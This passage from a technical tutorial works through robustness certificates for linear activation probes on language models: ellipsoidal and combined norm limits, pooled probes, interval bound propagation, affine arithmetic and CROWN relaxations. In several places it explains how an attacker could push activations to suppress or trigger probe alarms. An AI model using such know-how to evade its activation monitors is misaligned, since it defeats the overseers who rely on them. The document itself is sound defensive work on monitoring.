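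*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment that perturbs a model's activations only within the subspace spanned by their top principal components, the directions in which they vary most. If w has no special relation to such a subspace, its projection onto the subspace has roughly √(m/d) times the length of w, where m is the dimension of the subspace. For 64 dimensions out of 4,096, this factor is one eighth, so the radius is about eight times larger. The larger radius is valid only if nothing can push the activation out of the subspace.

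### Fitting the shape to data

The shape of the perturbation set can greatly affect how many inputs can be certified. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network that detects spammers, using ε = 0.3 for both shapes. They certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts with an ordinary ball and 80.2% with an ellipsoid based on the covariance of the data.

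They present this as better certification, but the network was equally robust in both cases. The two percentages are for different guarantees, and 0.3 means something different in each. Dividing Σ by four would double every certified radius of a linear probe, but the probe would not withstand any additional perturbations. *ANCER* (2021) compares certified regions by volume, which removes this effect of scale, but a region with a large volume can still exclude the perturbations that matter.

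An experiment with real attacks gives better support for shapes based on data. Erdemir and colleagues trained two detectors of malicious PDF files, one against perturbations from a ball and one against perturbations from an ellipsoid fitted to harmless files. The detector trained with the ellipsoid caught 92.9% of files altered by EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects inside a PDF, while the detector trained with the ball caught 87.4%. This suggests that the ellipsoid was closer to what real attackers can do, though the experiment tested training, not certificates.

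For a certificate, it makes most sense to estimate Σ from measured perturbations, the differences between original and altered vectors. The covariance of the activations describes how one text differs from another, which may have little to do with how a typing error or a rounding error changes the activations for a single text. Estimating Σ from perturbations can also give ε a concrete meaning, because if 99% of a fresh sample of perturbations fall inside the ellipsoid, roughly the same share of future perturbations from the same source should too.

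The danger is in directions that rarely or never appear in the sample. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 perturbations of a 4,096-dimensional activation has zero variance in more than 3,000 directions, and the resulting ellipsoid allows no movement in any of them. A tiny variance has almost the same effect. If the example had a fourth coordinate with a weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.001, uncorrelated with the rest, it would add only 0.0001 to wᵀΣw, which was 0.66 in the uncorrelated case, so the certified radius would stay at 1.85. But lowering that coordinate by 0.16 would flip the decision. A change of 160 standard deviations is very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker who controls that coordinate could still make it.

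One remedy is to add a small constant λ² to every variance, which gives M(w) = ε√(wᵀΣw + λ²‖w‖₂²). With λ = 0.05, the radius in this example falls from 1.85 to 1.56. The value of λ cannot be determined from the data, because λ is meant to cover changes that the data do not contain.

### Combining two limits

We may know both that no coordinate changes by more than ε∞ and that the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε2. The smaller of the output bounds computed from each limit alone is sound, but it is not always exact, because the perturbation that attains it may break the other limit.

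To use both limits at once, we can split the weights into two parts, w = u + v. Every allowed δ satisfies w·δ = u·δ + v·δ ≤ ε∞‖u‖1 + ε2‖v‖2, so every split gives a sound bound. *Extremality of Convex Sets with Some Applications* (Mordukhovich and Nam, 2016) proves a general theorem on intersections of convex sets, which implies that the smallest such bound equals the exact maximum of w·δ.

For the example probe with ε∞ = 0.2 and ε2 = 0.3, the ℓ∞ limit alone gives a maximum shift of 0.7, and the ℓ2 limit alone gives 0.687. Splitting w into u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (1, −1, 0.5) gives a bound of 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.65. The perturbation (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) obeys both limits and raises the score by exactly 0.65, so no split can give a smaller bound.

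In general, the best δ is proportional to w, except that each coordinate's magnitude is capped at ε∞. If every coordinate with a nonzero weight has reached this cap and δ is still shorter than the ℓ2 limit allows, the ℓ2 limit has no effect.

Applying both limits can tighten the bound more in high dimensions. For a probe with one weight of 64 and 4,096 weights of 1, the maximum shift is 41.6 under ε∞ = 0.01 alone, 45.3 under ε2 = 0.5 alone, and 32.6 under both.

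### Activations of fixed length

Many language models rescale their activations before each block of computation, usually with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. As *Angular Steering* (2025) describes, this places the vector on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of coordinates. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which stretches the sphere into a fixed ellipsoid.

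If the length of h cannot change, a perturbation can only rotate it. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) writes a rotation by an angle θ as cos θ·h + ‖h‖ sin θ·z/‖z‖, where z is perpendicular to h. Taking the dot product with w shows that the rotation that changes the probe's output most turns h directly towards or away from w.

Let R be the length of h and φ the angle between h and w. If h can rotate by at most θ, the highest score is ‖w‖₂R cos(φ − θ) + b and the lowest is ‖w‖₂R cos(φ + θ) + b. If θ exceeds φ, h can line up with w, and the highest score is ‖w‖₂R + b. If φ + θ exceeds 180°, the lowest score is −‖w‖₂R + b. In the example, h and w both have length 2.29 and the angle between them is 61.6°. A rotation of up to 10° keeps the score in [0.66, 2.26], and a rotation of about 17.5° can flip the decision.

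David and colleagues found that typing errors rotate activations but barely change their length. They use a simpler bound, ‖w‖2 multiplied by the straight-line distance between the old and new vectors, 2R sin(θ/2). For a 10° rotation, this gives the interval [0.58, 2.42], which is sound but wider than necessary because a rotation usually cannot move h exactly parallel to w.

If the probe reads the activation after the gain, we can multiply each probe weight by the corresponding gain and treat the vector as lying on the sphere. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that LayerNorm, an older operation, also removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). For LayerNorm, we must therefore also subtract the average of the adjusted weights from each of them.

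If a vector has length R before normalisation, a change of Euclidean size ε < R made at that point rotates it by at most arcsin(ε/R). But many probes read the activation before normalisation, including those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The change can also alter the length of the activation these probes read, so a certificate that covers only rotations needs separate evidence that the length stays fixed.

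### Probes that pool over tokens

If a probe averages the scores of n tokens and token j's activation can change by at most εⱼ, that token's score shifts by at most εⱼ‖w‖*. The average therefore shifts by at most ‖w‖* times the average of the εⱼ, and this bound is exact. Changing only one token in a hundred shifts the average by a hundredth of the shift in that token's score, but changing every token by up to ε can shift the average by the full ε‖w‖*.

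David and colleagues found that typing errors near the end of a message reduced the detection rate of a probe that read only the last token by 12.0 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points. With errors in every second word, the losses were 6.9 and 4.5 points, respectively.

For a probe that reports the highest token score, the range runs from the largest of the tokens' lower limits to the largest of their upper limits. If every token has the same ε, both ends lie ε‖w‖* from the original maximum. If ε differs between tokens, either end can come from a token that did not originally have the highest score. Suppose two tokens score 1.5 and 0.9, and their scores can shift by 1 and 0.1 respectively. The lowest possible maximum is 0.8, set by the second token. An attacker can cause an alarm by raising a single token's score above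 the threshold, but to suppress one they have to lower every token that scores above it.

Some probes average first and then take a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues tested one that averages the scores in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and reports the highest average, so changing one token's score moves the output by at most a fortieth of that change. Kramár and colleagues describe another that keeps a running average, adding half of the new token's score to half of the previous average. All these operations increase with every token's score, so the output is highest when every score is at its maximum and lowest when every score is at its minimum.

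In an attention probe, the weight given to each token depends on the activations. If each token's contribution is a linear score, the weighted average still lies between the lowest and highest token scores. Bounds on those scores therefore give a sound range for each such average, though often a wide one.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) uses another form of maximum pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate across all tokens. The formula ε‖w‖2 is unsound for this pooling because different coordinates may take their values from different tokens. Suppose w = (1, 1), and one token supplies the first coordinate while another supplies the second. If each token's activation can move by an ℓ2 distance of ε, both coordinates can rise by ε. The score then rises by 2ε, more than the 1.41ε that the formula allows. The larger bound ε‖w‖1 is always sound here, because no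 coordinate of any token can change by more than ε.

All the bounds for pooled probes assume that token activations can change independently, but in a transformer they cannot. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, each activation already contains information from the preceding tokens, so editing one word changes its own activation and those of later tokens together. Assuming independence adds combinations of changes that never occur. The bound stays sound, because enlarging the perturbation set cannot lower the maximum output, but it may be much too wide.

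Suppose the second of two tokens always changes by half as much as the first, in the opposite direction. If the first can move by up to ε, independent limits of ε and 0.5ε allow the average score to shift by 0.75ε‖w‖*, three times the true maximum of 0.25ε‖w‖*. Even this wider bound is sound only if the limits for later tokens include the effects of earlier edits. An unedited word can have a limit of zero only if it comes before every edit in a strictly left-to-right model.

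## Interval arithmetic through one and several linear maps

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. For a single linear score under an ℓ∞ limit, it gives the exact range derived earlier. In longer calculations, it treats every range as independent of the others, so the result is still sound but allows for combinations of values that never occur. Bounds for pooled probes have the same weakness when we assume that token activations change independently. For a stack of linear maps, the range can be thousands of times too wide, even though finding the exact range takes little computation.

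### Adding and scaling intervals

Linear maps need only two rules. To add two intervals, we add the lower ends and add the upper ends, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. To multiply an interval by a constant, we multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative. For example, −1 × [0.2, 0.8] = [−0.8, −0.2].

The earlier example probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, and its input is h = (1, 0.5, 2). If each coordinate of h can move by up to 0.3, the coordinates lie in [0.7, 1.3], [0.2, 0.8] and [1.7, 2.3]. Multiplying by the weights gives [1.4, 2.6], [−0.8, −0.2] and [0.85, 1.15]. These intervals sum to [1.45, 3.55], and adding b gives [0.45, 2.55], the same range as the dual norm gave.

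An interval is often easier to describe by its centre and its radius, meaning half its width. (This radius is unrelated to a certified radius.) Adding intervals adds their centres and their radii. Multiplying an interval by a constant k multiplies its centre by k and its radius by |k|. A box is a set of vectors in which each coordinate has its own interval. If a box has centre c and a vector of radii r, applying interval arithmetic to the linear map Wx + b gives a box with centre Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W.

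For a single score, W has one row, w. If every coordinate has radius ε, the score has radius ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁, which matches the dual-norm result for an ℓ∞ limit. The rule is also exact when each coordinate has its own limit, because each coordinate enters the sum once and all of them can take their worst-case values at the same time.

If W has several rows, the rule still gives the exact range of each output, so the resulting box is the smallest one that contains all the possible outputs (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024, *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*). But the box can contain combinations of outputs that no input produces. Any later step that uses the box has to allow for these combinations, and because radii only add, no later step can remove the excess.

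### Putting a box around a round set

Precision is first lost when the perturbation set isn't a box. Suppose the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.3. Each coordinate can then move by up to 0.3, so the smallest box around the ball has a radius of 0.3 in every coordinate. Using this box instead of the ball widens the score's range from 1.5 ± 0.69 to 1.5 ± 1.05 and reduces the certified ℓ2 radius from 0.655 to 0.429. The bounds are looser because the box includes points outside the ball, such as its corners, which are 0.52 from the centre.

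The range is too wide by a factor of ‖w‖1/‖w‖2, which is 1.53 here but can reach 64 in 4,096 dimensions. Under an ℓ1 limit, the factor rises to ‖w‖1/‖w‖∞, which can be as large as the number of coordinates.

We can avoid this loss by applying the dual norm to the original set and using intervals only afterwards. If the first map has several outputs, we can compute each output's exact range from the dual norm of its row of weights. Together, these ranges form a box that ignores any dependence between the outputs, so the bounds from later steps can still be loose.

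### Subtracting scores that share an input

Suppose two classes have weight vectors w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (1.5, 1), and each input coordinate can move by up to ε. The interval for the first score has radius 3ε, and the interval for the second has radius 2.5ε. Subtracting the intervals gives a radius of 5.5ε, because radii add under subtraction. But both scores depend on the same input, so their difference is a linear score with weights (0.5, 0), and its true radius is only 0.5ε.

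Overestimating the range by a factor of eleven reduces the certified radius by the same factor. If the first class leads by 0.5, its lead holds for every ε below 1, but the separate intervals certify it only for ε below 0.091. In the earlier three-class example, bounding classes A and B separately limited the certified radius to 0.077 for the same reason.

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable in a calculation as a separate variable, which is known as the dependency problem. If x lies in [1, 2], interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1], although it is always zero. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of adding 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. The x and y terms cancel, so the sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3], but interval arithmetic puts it in [−5, 9].

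For competing linear scores, the remedy is again to subtract the weight vectors before computing bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) instead defines the worst-case score difference as the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the upper bound on its rival's. This bound is sound, but it is looser than necessary whenever perturbations move the two scores together.

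### Stacking linear maps

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the centre-and-radius rule layer by layer, using each layer's output box as the next layer's input. In most networks, it must also pass the box through nonlinear functions such as ReLU, but it can lose precision even when every layer is linear.

Consider the map

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), followed by a probe with weights (1, 1). If each input can move by up to ε, each of the two intermediate values can move by up to 2ε. IBP therefore gives the probe's score a radius of 4ε. But the score is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so its true radius is 2ε.

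The difference arises because interval arithmetic replaces the set of possible intermediate values with a larger box. The possible inputs fill a square, which W maps to a diamond whose corners lie 2ε from the centre along the axes. The smallest box around the diamond has twice its area. The probe's score is highest at a corner of that box, where both intermediate values have risen by 2ε. To reach that corner, x₁ would have to rise by 2ε, twice its limit. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, because each step wraps the true set in a new box. Its size depends on the next linear map. A probe with weights (1, 0) would use only the first intermediate value, so its range would be exact.

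Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, interval arithmetic loosens the bound in the example twice. Replacing the ℓ2 ball with a box at the input gives the score a radius of 4ε. If we use the dual norm for the first map instead, each intermediate value has a radius of √2ε and the score has a radius of 2.83ε. The exact radius is still 2ε.

Wrapping gets worse quickly with more layers. Krukowski and colleagues analyse orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They show that a random orthogonal map in n dimensions typically multiplies the radii of a box by about √(2n/π), and that k such maps in a row multiply the IBP radii by about (√(2n/π))ᵏ. But several orthogonal maps in a row are equivalent to a single orthogonal map, so the exact radii grow by a factor of only about √(2n/π). With three maps, the exact radii grow about 8 times and the IBP radii about 500 times in 100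 dimensions, compared with about 51 and 133,000 times in 4,096 dimensions. The estimate is for random maps, and an orthogonal map that only reorders the coordinates causes no wrapping.

A box can even grow without limit while the true set stays small. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example adapted from Ramon Moore's work in the 1960s. At each step, the map 0.6 × [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] rotates a state vector by 45° and shrinks it to 85% of its length, then a new input between −ε and ε adds at most 0.5ε to each coordinate. The state's length never exceeds 4.7ε. But IBP multiplies the box's radii by the absolute values of the map's entries, so the box grows by 20% per step even before the new input is added. After 50 steps, its radius in each coordinate is about 22,700ε.

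A set that keeps its shape under rotation avoids this. In the same example, a disk of radius 4.7ε is always large enough to contain all the possible states. Xie and Alanwar study repeated two-dimensional maps that only rotate and scale, with one bounded input added at each step. They prove that the disk's radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state.

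Boxes do not wrap if every map has only nonnegative entries, or if every map only rescales each coordinate. For example, Kramár and colleagues' running average of token scores has two positive weights, so intervals for independent token scores give an exact range for a conversation of any length. This guarantee does not cover recurrent probes that mix their memory with both positive and negative weights. Xie and Alanwar construct a recurrent network with two memory units in which the effects of a perturbation die away over time, yet for any ε > 0 the IBP box for its state eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide.

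### Keeping the cancellations

Multiplying the matrices first is the simplest way to avoid wrapping in a stack of linear maps. If a probe with weights w and offset b is applied to the output of the map Wx + a, its score is w·(Wx + a) + b. This is a linear probe on x with weights Wᵀw and offset w·a + b. In the two-dimensional example, the new weights are (2, 0), which gives the correct radius of 2ε. For any other perturbation set, the support function gives the combined probe's exact range.

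Other linear steps may precede the probe. For example, a developer might standardise each activation coordinate, project the result onto a few hundred principal components and fit a probe to those. The perturbation limit applies to the original activation, so we should combine these steps with the probe into a single map before computing the bound.

Combining the layers takes less computation if we start from the probe's weights and work back, because each step then multiplies a vector by a matrix rather than a matrix by a matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a step takes about 17 million multiplications, as many as applying the layer to one vector. Multiplying two such matrices by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion. Either way, we do the calculation only once, because the combined weights are the same for every input.

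Affine arithmetic keeps the cancellations while working forwards. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, we write x₁ = c₁ + εe₁ and x₂ = c₂ + εe₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the unknowns. The two intermediate values are then

x₁ + x₂ = c₁ + c₂ + εe₁ + εe₂,

x₁ − x₂ = c₁ − c₂ + εe₁ − εe₂.

Adding these cancels the two e₂ terms and gives 2c₁ + 2εe₁. We convert the result to an interval only after this cancellation, so its radius is 2ε. The method also solves the dependency problem in the two-class example, because both scores contain the same unknowns and subtracting one score from the other leaves 0.5εe₁. According to de Figueiredo and Stolfi's *Affine Arithmetic* (2002), Comba and Stolfi introduced the method in 1993 to address this problem.

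For linear maps, affine arithmetic amounts to matrix multiplication, since the coefficients of the unknowns are the entries of the product. It is exact if the perturbation set is a box. Under an ℓ2 limit, adding the absolute values of the coefficients would again replace the ball with a box around it, which can loosen the bound, so we take the square root of the sum of their squares instead.

The main drawback of affine arithmetic is the storage it needs. A box in 4,096 dimensions takes 8,192 numbers, while an affine description of the same vector may need a coefficient for every pair of input and output coordinates, or almost 17 million. Working backwards from a single probe takes only 4,096. Affine arithmetic is more useful when there are nonlinear layers between the linear maps, because the matrices can no longer be multiplied in advance. Each nonlinear step adds new unknowns to cover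 the error of approximating it by a linear function.

Krukowski and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with ReLU layers. They compared its output ranges with the smallest box that contained the outputs for 1,000 random perturbations, since the true range must be at least as wide as that box. For the medium and large networks trained on MNIST, the ranges from affine arithmetic were close to this minimum, so they were also close to the true ranges. IBP often gave a range of width 1 for a probability, which covers every possible value. A related technique, doubleton arithmetic, gave almost the same ranges as affine arithmetic but was too slow for the larger networks.

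### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how much precision IBP loses using propagation tightness, τ, which is the width of the smallest correct interval for an output divided by the width of the IBP interval. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and 0.01 means its interval is 100 times as wide as necessary. The two-dimensional example has a tightness of 2ε/4ε = 0.5, and a linear probe on its own always has a tightness of 1 under an ℓ∞ limit.

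For a stack of linear maps W₁, W₂, …, W_L and a vector ε of input radii, they prove that

- the exact output radii are |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁|ε,
- the IBP output radii are |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|ε.

The exact radius and the IBP radius differ only in whether we take absolute values after or before multiplying the matrices. Each entry of the product is a sum over the paths from an input coordinate to an output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. In the example, the paths from x₁ contribute 1 and 1, and those from x₂ contribute 1 and −1. The exact radius is therefore (|1 + 1| + |1 − 1|)ε = 2ε, and the IBP radius is (|1| + |1| + |1| + |−1|)ε = 4ε.

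For two layers, IBP is therefore exact for every box if and only if no paths cancel, meaning that all nonzero path products between a given input and a given output have the same sign. Nonnegative weights satisfy this condition, and so do some weights with mixed signs. If the second row of W in the example were (1, 1) instead of (1, −1), all four paths would be positive. If both rows were (1, −1), both paths from x₁ would be positive and both from x₂ negative, so IBP would again be exact.

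This rarely happens by chance. With ten intermediate coordinates and random signs, the ten paths from any one input to the output all have the same sign with probability 1 in 512, and this condition must hold for every input.

With more than one output, the condition also restricts what the network can compute. Mao and colleagues prove that if all the weights are nonzero and IBP is exact, then for any two inputs and any two outputs, the signs of three of the four overall effects determine the sign of the fourth. For example, if one feature raises the scores of both cats and dogs, a second feature cannot raise one score and lower the other. In such a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. A classifier often needs features that favour one class over another, so exact IBP can conflict with accuracy.

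### Random weights make the intervals loose

Networks normally start training with random weights, and Mao and colleagues calculate the tightness at that point. Consider two linear layers with n coordinates between them and weights drawn independently from normal distributions centred on zero. There are n paths between each input and each output. The sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to n, while the sum of the signed values typically grows only in proportion to √n, because positive and negative terms largely cancel. The tightness is therefore about √(π/(2n)). (Strictly, this is the ratio of the average exact width to the average IBP width.)

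At a layer width of 500, the tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. At a layer width of 4,096, the tightness is about 0.02 and the interval is 51 times too wide. Smaller initial weights do not help, because they shrink the IBP interval and the exact interval by the same factor.

Tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers. Mao and colleagues prove that with L layers it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For six layers with a width of 500, that is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP interval is more than 5,000 times too wide. The actual tightness may be even lower, since the bound includes only one loss for each pair of layers. Krukowski and colleagues' estimate for random orthogonal maps has a loss of the same size at every layer after the first, which would give a tightness below one millionth.

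A narrow layer causes a different problem. Mao and colleagues consider data that lie in a random k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. One linear map compresses each vector to k numbers, and a second reconstructs it. The two maps together leave every data point unchanged but enlarge a box around it. For k = 64, the exact radius of a reconstructed coordinate averages about 6.4 times the original radius, and the IBP radius averages about 41 times the original. The exact radius grows because the input box also includes vectors outside the subspace, which the reconstruction changes.

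Mao and colleagues have also written all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### Training for tightness and its price

IBP training minimises the loss at the worst scores that the IBP intervals allow. It can reduce this loss by narrowing the intervals, for example by arranging the signs of the weights so that fewer paths cancel. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss due to perturbations cannot reduce tightness. The proof assumes that every input-output pair has the same tightness, and that weight changes affect the exact radii proportionally less than the IBP radii.

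The experiments use ReLU networks, which behave like a stack of linear maps for small enough changes to a given input. The definition of tightness for a ReLU network uses these local maps. On a small MNIST network, tightness calculated this way differed from the true tightness by at most 0.5% on average for pixel changes up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

The next experiment compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a four-layer network. Each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. Adversarial training uses damaging perturbations found by an attack. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around such a perturbation, while IBP training applies it to the whole perturbation set. COLT does not use IBP, and IBP-R uses it only as a weak penalty.

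| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP training | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.)

Accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls steadily as the IBP intervals get tighter. It is 5.6 percentage points lower with SABR than with adversarial training, and 18.2 points lower with IBP training. The adversarially trained network's IBP intervals are about 1,000 times too wide, while the IBP-trained network's are about 1.25 times too wide.

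The extra tightness didn't increase certified accuracy at this perturbation size. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033. This is possible because a more powerful verifier produced the certificates, and it can prove robustness even where IBP intervals are loose. At a perturbation size of 8/255, however, SABR and IBP training, with tightness above 0.9, certified about 31% of images, compared with 27.9% for IBP-R and 26.7% for COLT. High tightness therefore seems worthwhile only for larger perturbations.

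The methods in the table differ in more than tightness, so comparing them cannot show that tightness itself lowers accuracy. A second experiment isolates the cause better by changing only the size of the box that SABR propagates. At 2/255, shrinking this box reduced tightness but improved both ordinary and certified accuracy, until the box was 40% of its full size and tightness fell below 0.5. In a smaller network, the size of the propagated box predicted tightness better than the size of the perturbation set did. Together with the restriction on signs, these results are good evidence that IBP training lowers accuracy by making networks tighter than certification requires.

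Wider networks reduce this drawback somewhat. When Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising as they widened it, up to 16 times its usual width. Adding depth helped only up to seven layers. On test images, doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%.

We can compute a linear probe's exact output range whatever the signs of its weights, so the probe has no such trade-off between accuracy and tightness. The same holds for a probe on top of linear maps, once we combine them all into one map. The trade-off arises only when the certificate must also cover nonlinear layers below the probe.

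The accuracies in the table are out of date. Melis and colleagues reported in June 2026 that their method, AD-CERT, reaches 79.2% ordinary accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It combines an IBP loss with training to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. They report 67.5% and 56.0% for IBP training alone. These figures are for a seven-layer network, so better training does not account for all of the improvement over the table. The teacher had 88.7% ordinary accuracy and withstood a standard set of attacks on 72.4% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images tested, even with 1,000 seconds for each. AD-CERT made certification practical, with ordinary accuracy 9.5 points below the teacher's.

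Gaps of one or two points between the methods may reflect tuning alone. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched many settings for each method and found that researchers had tuned the older ones poorly. Better settings improved the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines IBP with tighter bounds, by nearly 6% at 2/255. They also found that choosing settings on the test images, a common practice, had inflated earlier results. A correction of this size can't explain the 18-point gap between adversarial training and IBP training.

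## Bounds when nonlinear layers lie beneath the probe

A probe's vector h is usually the output of earlier layers, which compute it from the model's input x. All the bounds so far assume a limit on the change in h. If we limit the change in x instead, the score becomes s(x) = w·h(x) + b, and the dual norm no longer gives its range, because the layers that turn x into h are nonlinear. Fast methods give sound bounds on the score, but often ones that are too wide. Computing the exact bounds can take exponential time, even with only one nonlinear layer beneath the probe.

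One small network is enough to compare the methods. It applies the two-dimensional map from the previous section, followed by the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The probe has weights (1, 1) and no offset, so its score is h₁ + h₂. The unperturbed input is (0, 0), and each coordinate can move by up to 1. Depending on which ReLUs have a positive input, the score equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None of these can exceed 2, and the input (1, 0) gives 2, so the true range is [0, 2].

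### Intervals through a ReLU

IBP alternates between applying the centre-and-radius rule to a linear map and applying ReLU to both ends of every resulting interval. The ReLU step is exact for a single neuron because ReLU, like the sigmoid, never decreases.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 2] and IBP puts the score in [0, 4]. A score of 4 would require x₁ = 2, but IBP cannot rule this out, for the same reason as with stacked linear maps. If the alarm threshold is 2.5, no allowed input can set off the alarm, but IBP cannot prove this. Multiplying the matrices in advance solved the problem for linear maps, but a ReLU between them makes that impossible.

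### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the cancellations survive. Many neurons don't need this. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can be either positive or negative, requires an approximation. For z between l and u, the two lines are

- above: u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ReLU's values at l and u,
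- below: αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for each ReLU gives

s ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the right-hand side is at most 3. This bound is tighter than IBP's 4 but still above the true maximum of 2.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into a general method called CROWN. To find an upper limit on the score, we replace each hidden value with its upper line if the probe's weight on it is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the layer's inputs, which we rewrite in terms of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating these steps down to the model's input gives a bound of the form s(x) ≤ λ·x + c. The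 right-hand side is the score of a linear probe on x, so its maximum is λ·x₀ + c + ε‖λ‖*, where x₀ is the unperturbed input. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives the lower limit.

In the example, λ = (1, 0) and c = 2, so the ℓ∞ bound is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The method also handles other norms without putting a box around the perturbation set. If x can move by an ℓ2 distance of 1, each hidden neuron's input lies within √2 of zero. The same steps then give s ≤ x₁ + √2, so the bound is 2.41. The true maximum is again 2, and IBP gives 2.83 even with the dual norm for the first layer.

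There is no longer a formula for the certified radius, because the lines themselves change with ε. Verifiers find a radius by bisection instead.

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, but it affects how tight the bound is. If both neurons in the example use the same α, the lower line gives s ≥ 2αx₁, so the lower limit is −2α. Setting α = 0 gives 0, which is the exact minimum and matches IBP's limit, while α = 1 gives a worse limit of −2. CROWN chooses α = 0 or α = 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves less area between the lines. In the example, the two areas are equal, so the rule doesn't favor α = 0 even though it gives the best limit and α = 1 gives the worst. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient descent to choose all the slopes together, as *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) explains.

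Curved functions such as tanh can also be enclosed between two lines. Where tanh bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a chord lies below it. Where it bends upwards, the chord lies above it and the tangent below. The bound is sound as long as the upper line stays above the function and the lower line stays below it over the whole interval [l, u]. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses a separate procedure to check this for every neuron.

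### Comparing lines with intervals

Linear relaxation improves most on IBP when the perturbation is small. Suppose the unperturbed input in the example is (1, 0) and each coordinate can move by 0.4. Both neurons then have inputs in [0.2, 1.8], so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the score is exactly 2x₁. Linear relaxation gives the true range, 2 ± 0.8, while IBP gives 2 ± 1.6. Linear relaxation is exact whenever no neuron's input can change sign.

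*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes an algorithm, IBP-Lin, that includes both IBP and CROWN. For each layer, the user chooses how many layers to substitute backwards when computing the limits l and u. Choosing zero for every layer gives IBP, and substituting all the way to the input for every layer gives CROWN. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and makes one backward pass from the final output.

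Tang proves a limit on how loose the bounds can be when the upper and lower lines are parallel. The limit depends on the vertical gap between the lines in each layer. It applies to IBP, whose lines are horizontal. For a neuron with inputs in [0.2, 1.8], the gap is 1.6 with horizontal lines and 0 with lines of slope 1. For inputs in [−2, 2], the gap is 2 with horizontal lines and 1 with lines of slope ½.

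A smaller gap can still give a worse limit at one end. Lines of slope ½ put the example's score in [−1, 3], which is as wide as IBP's [0, 4]. Both intervals are sound, so the score must lie in their intersection, [0, 3]. IBP-Lin takes this intersection at every layer, so the extra computation never makes the result worse.

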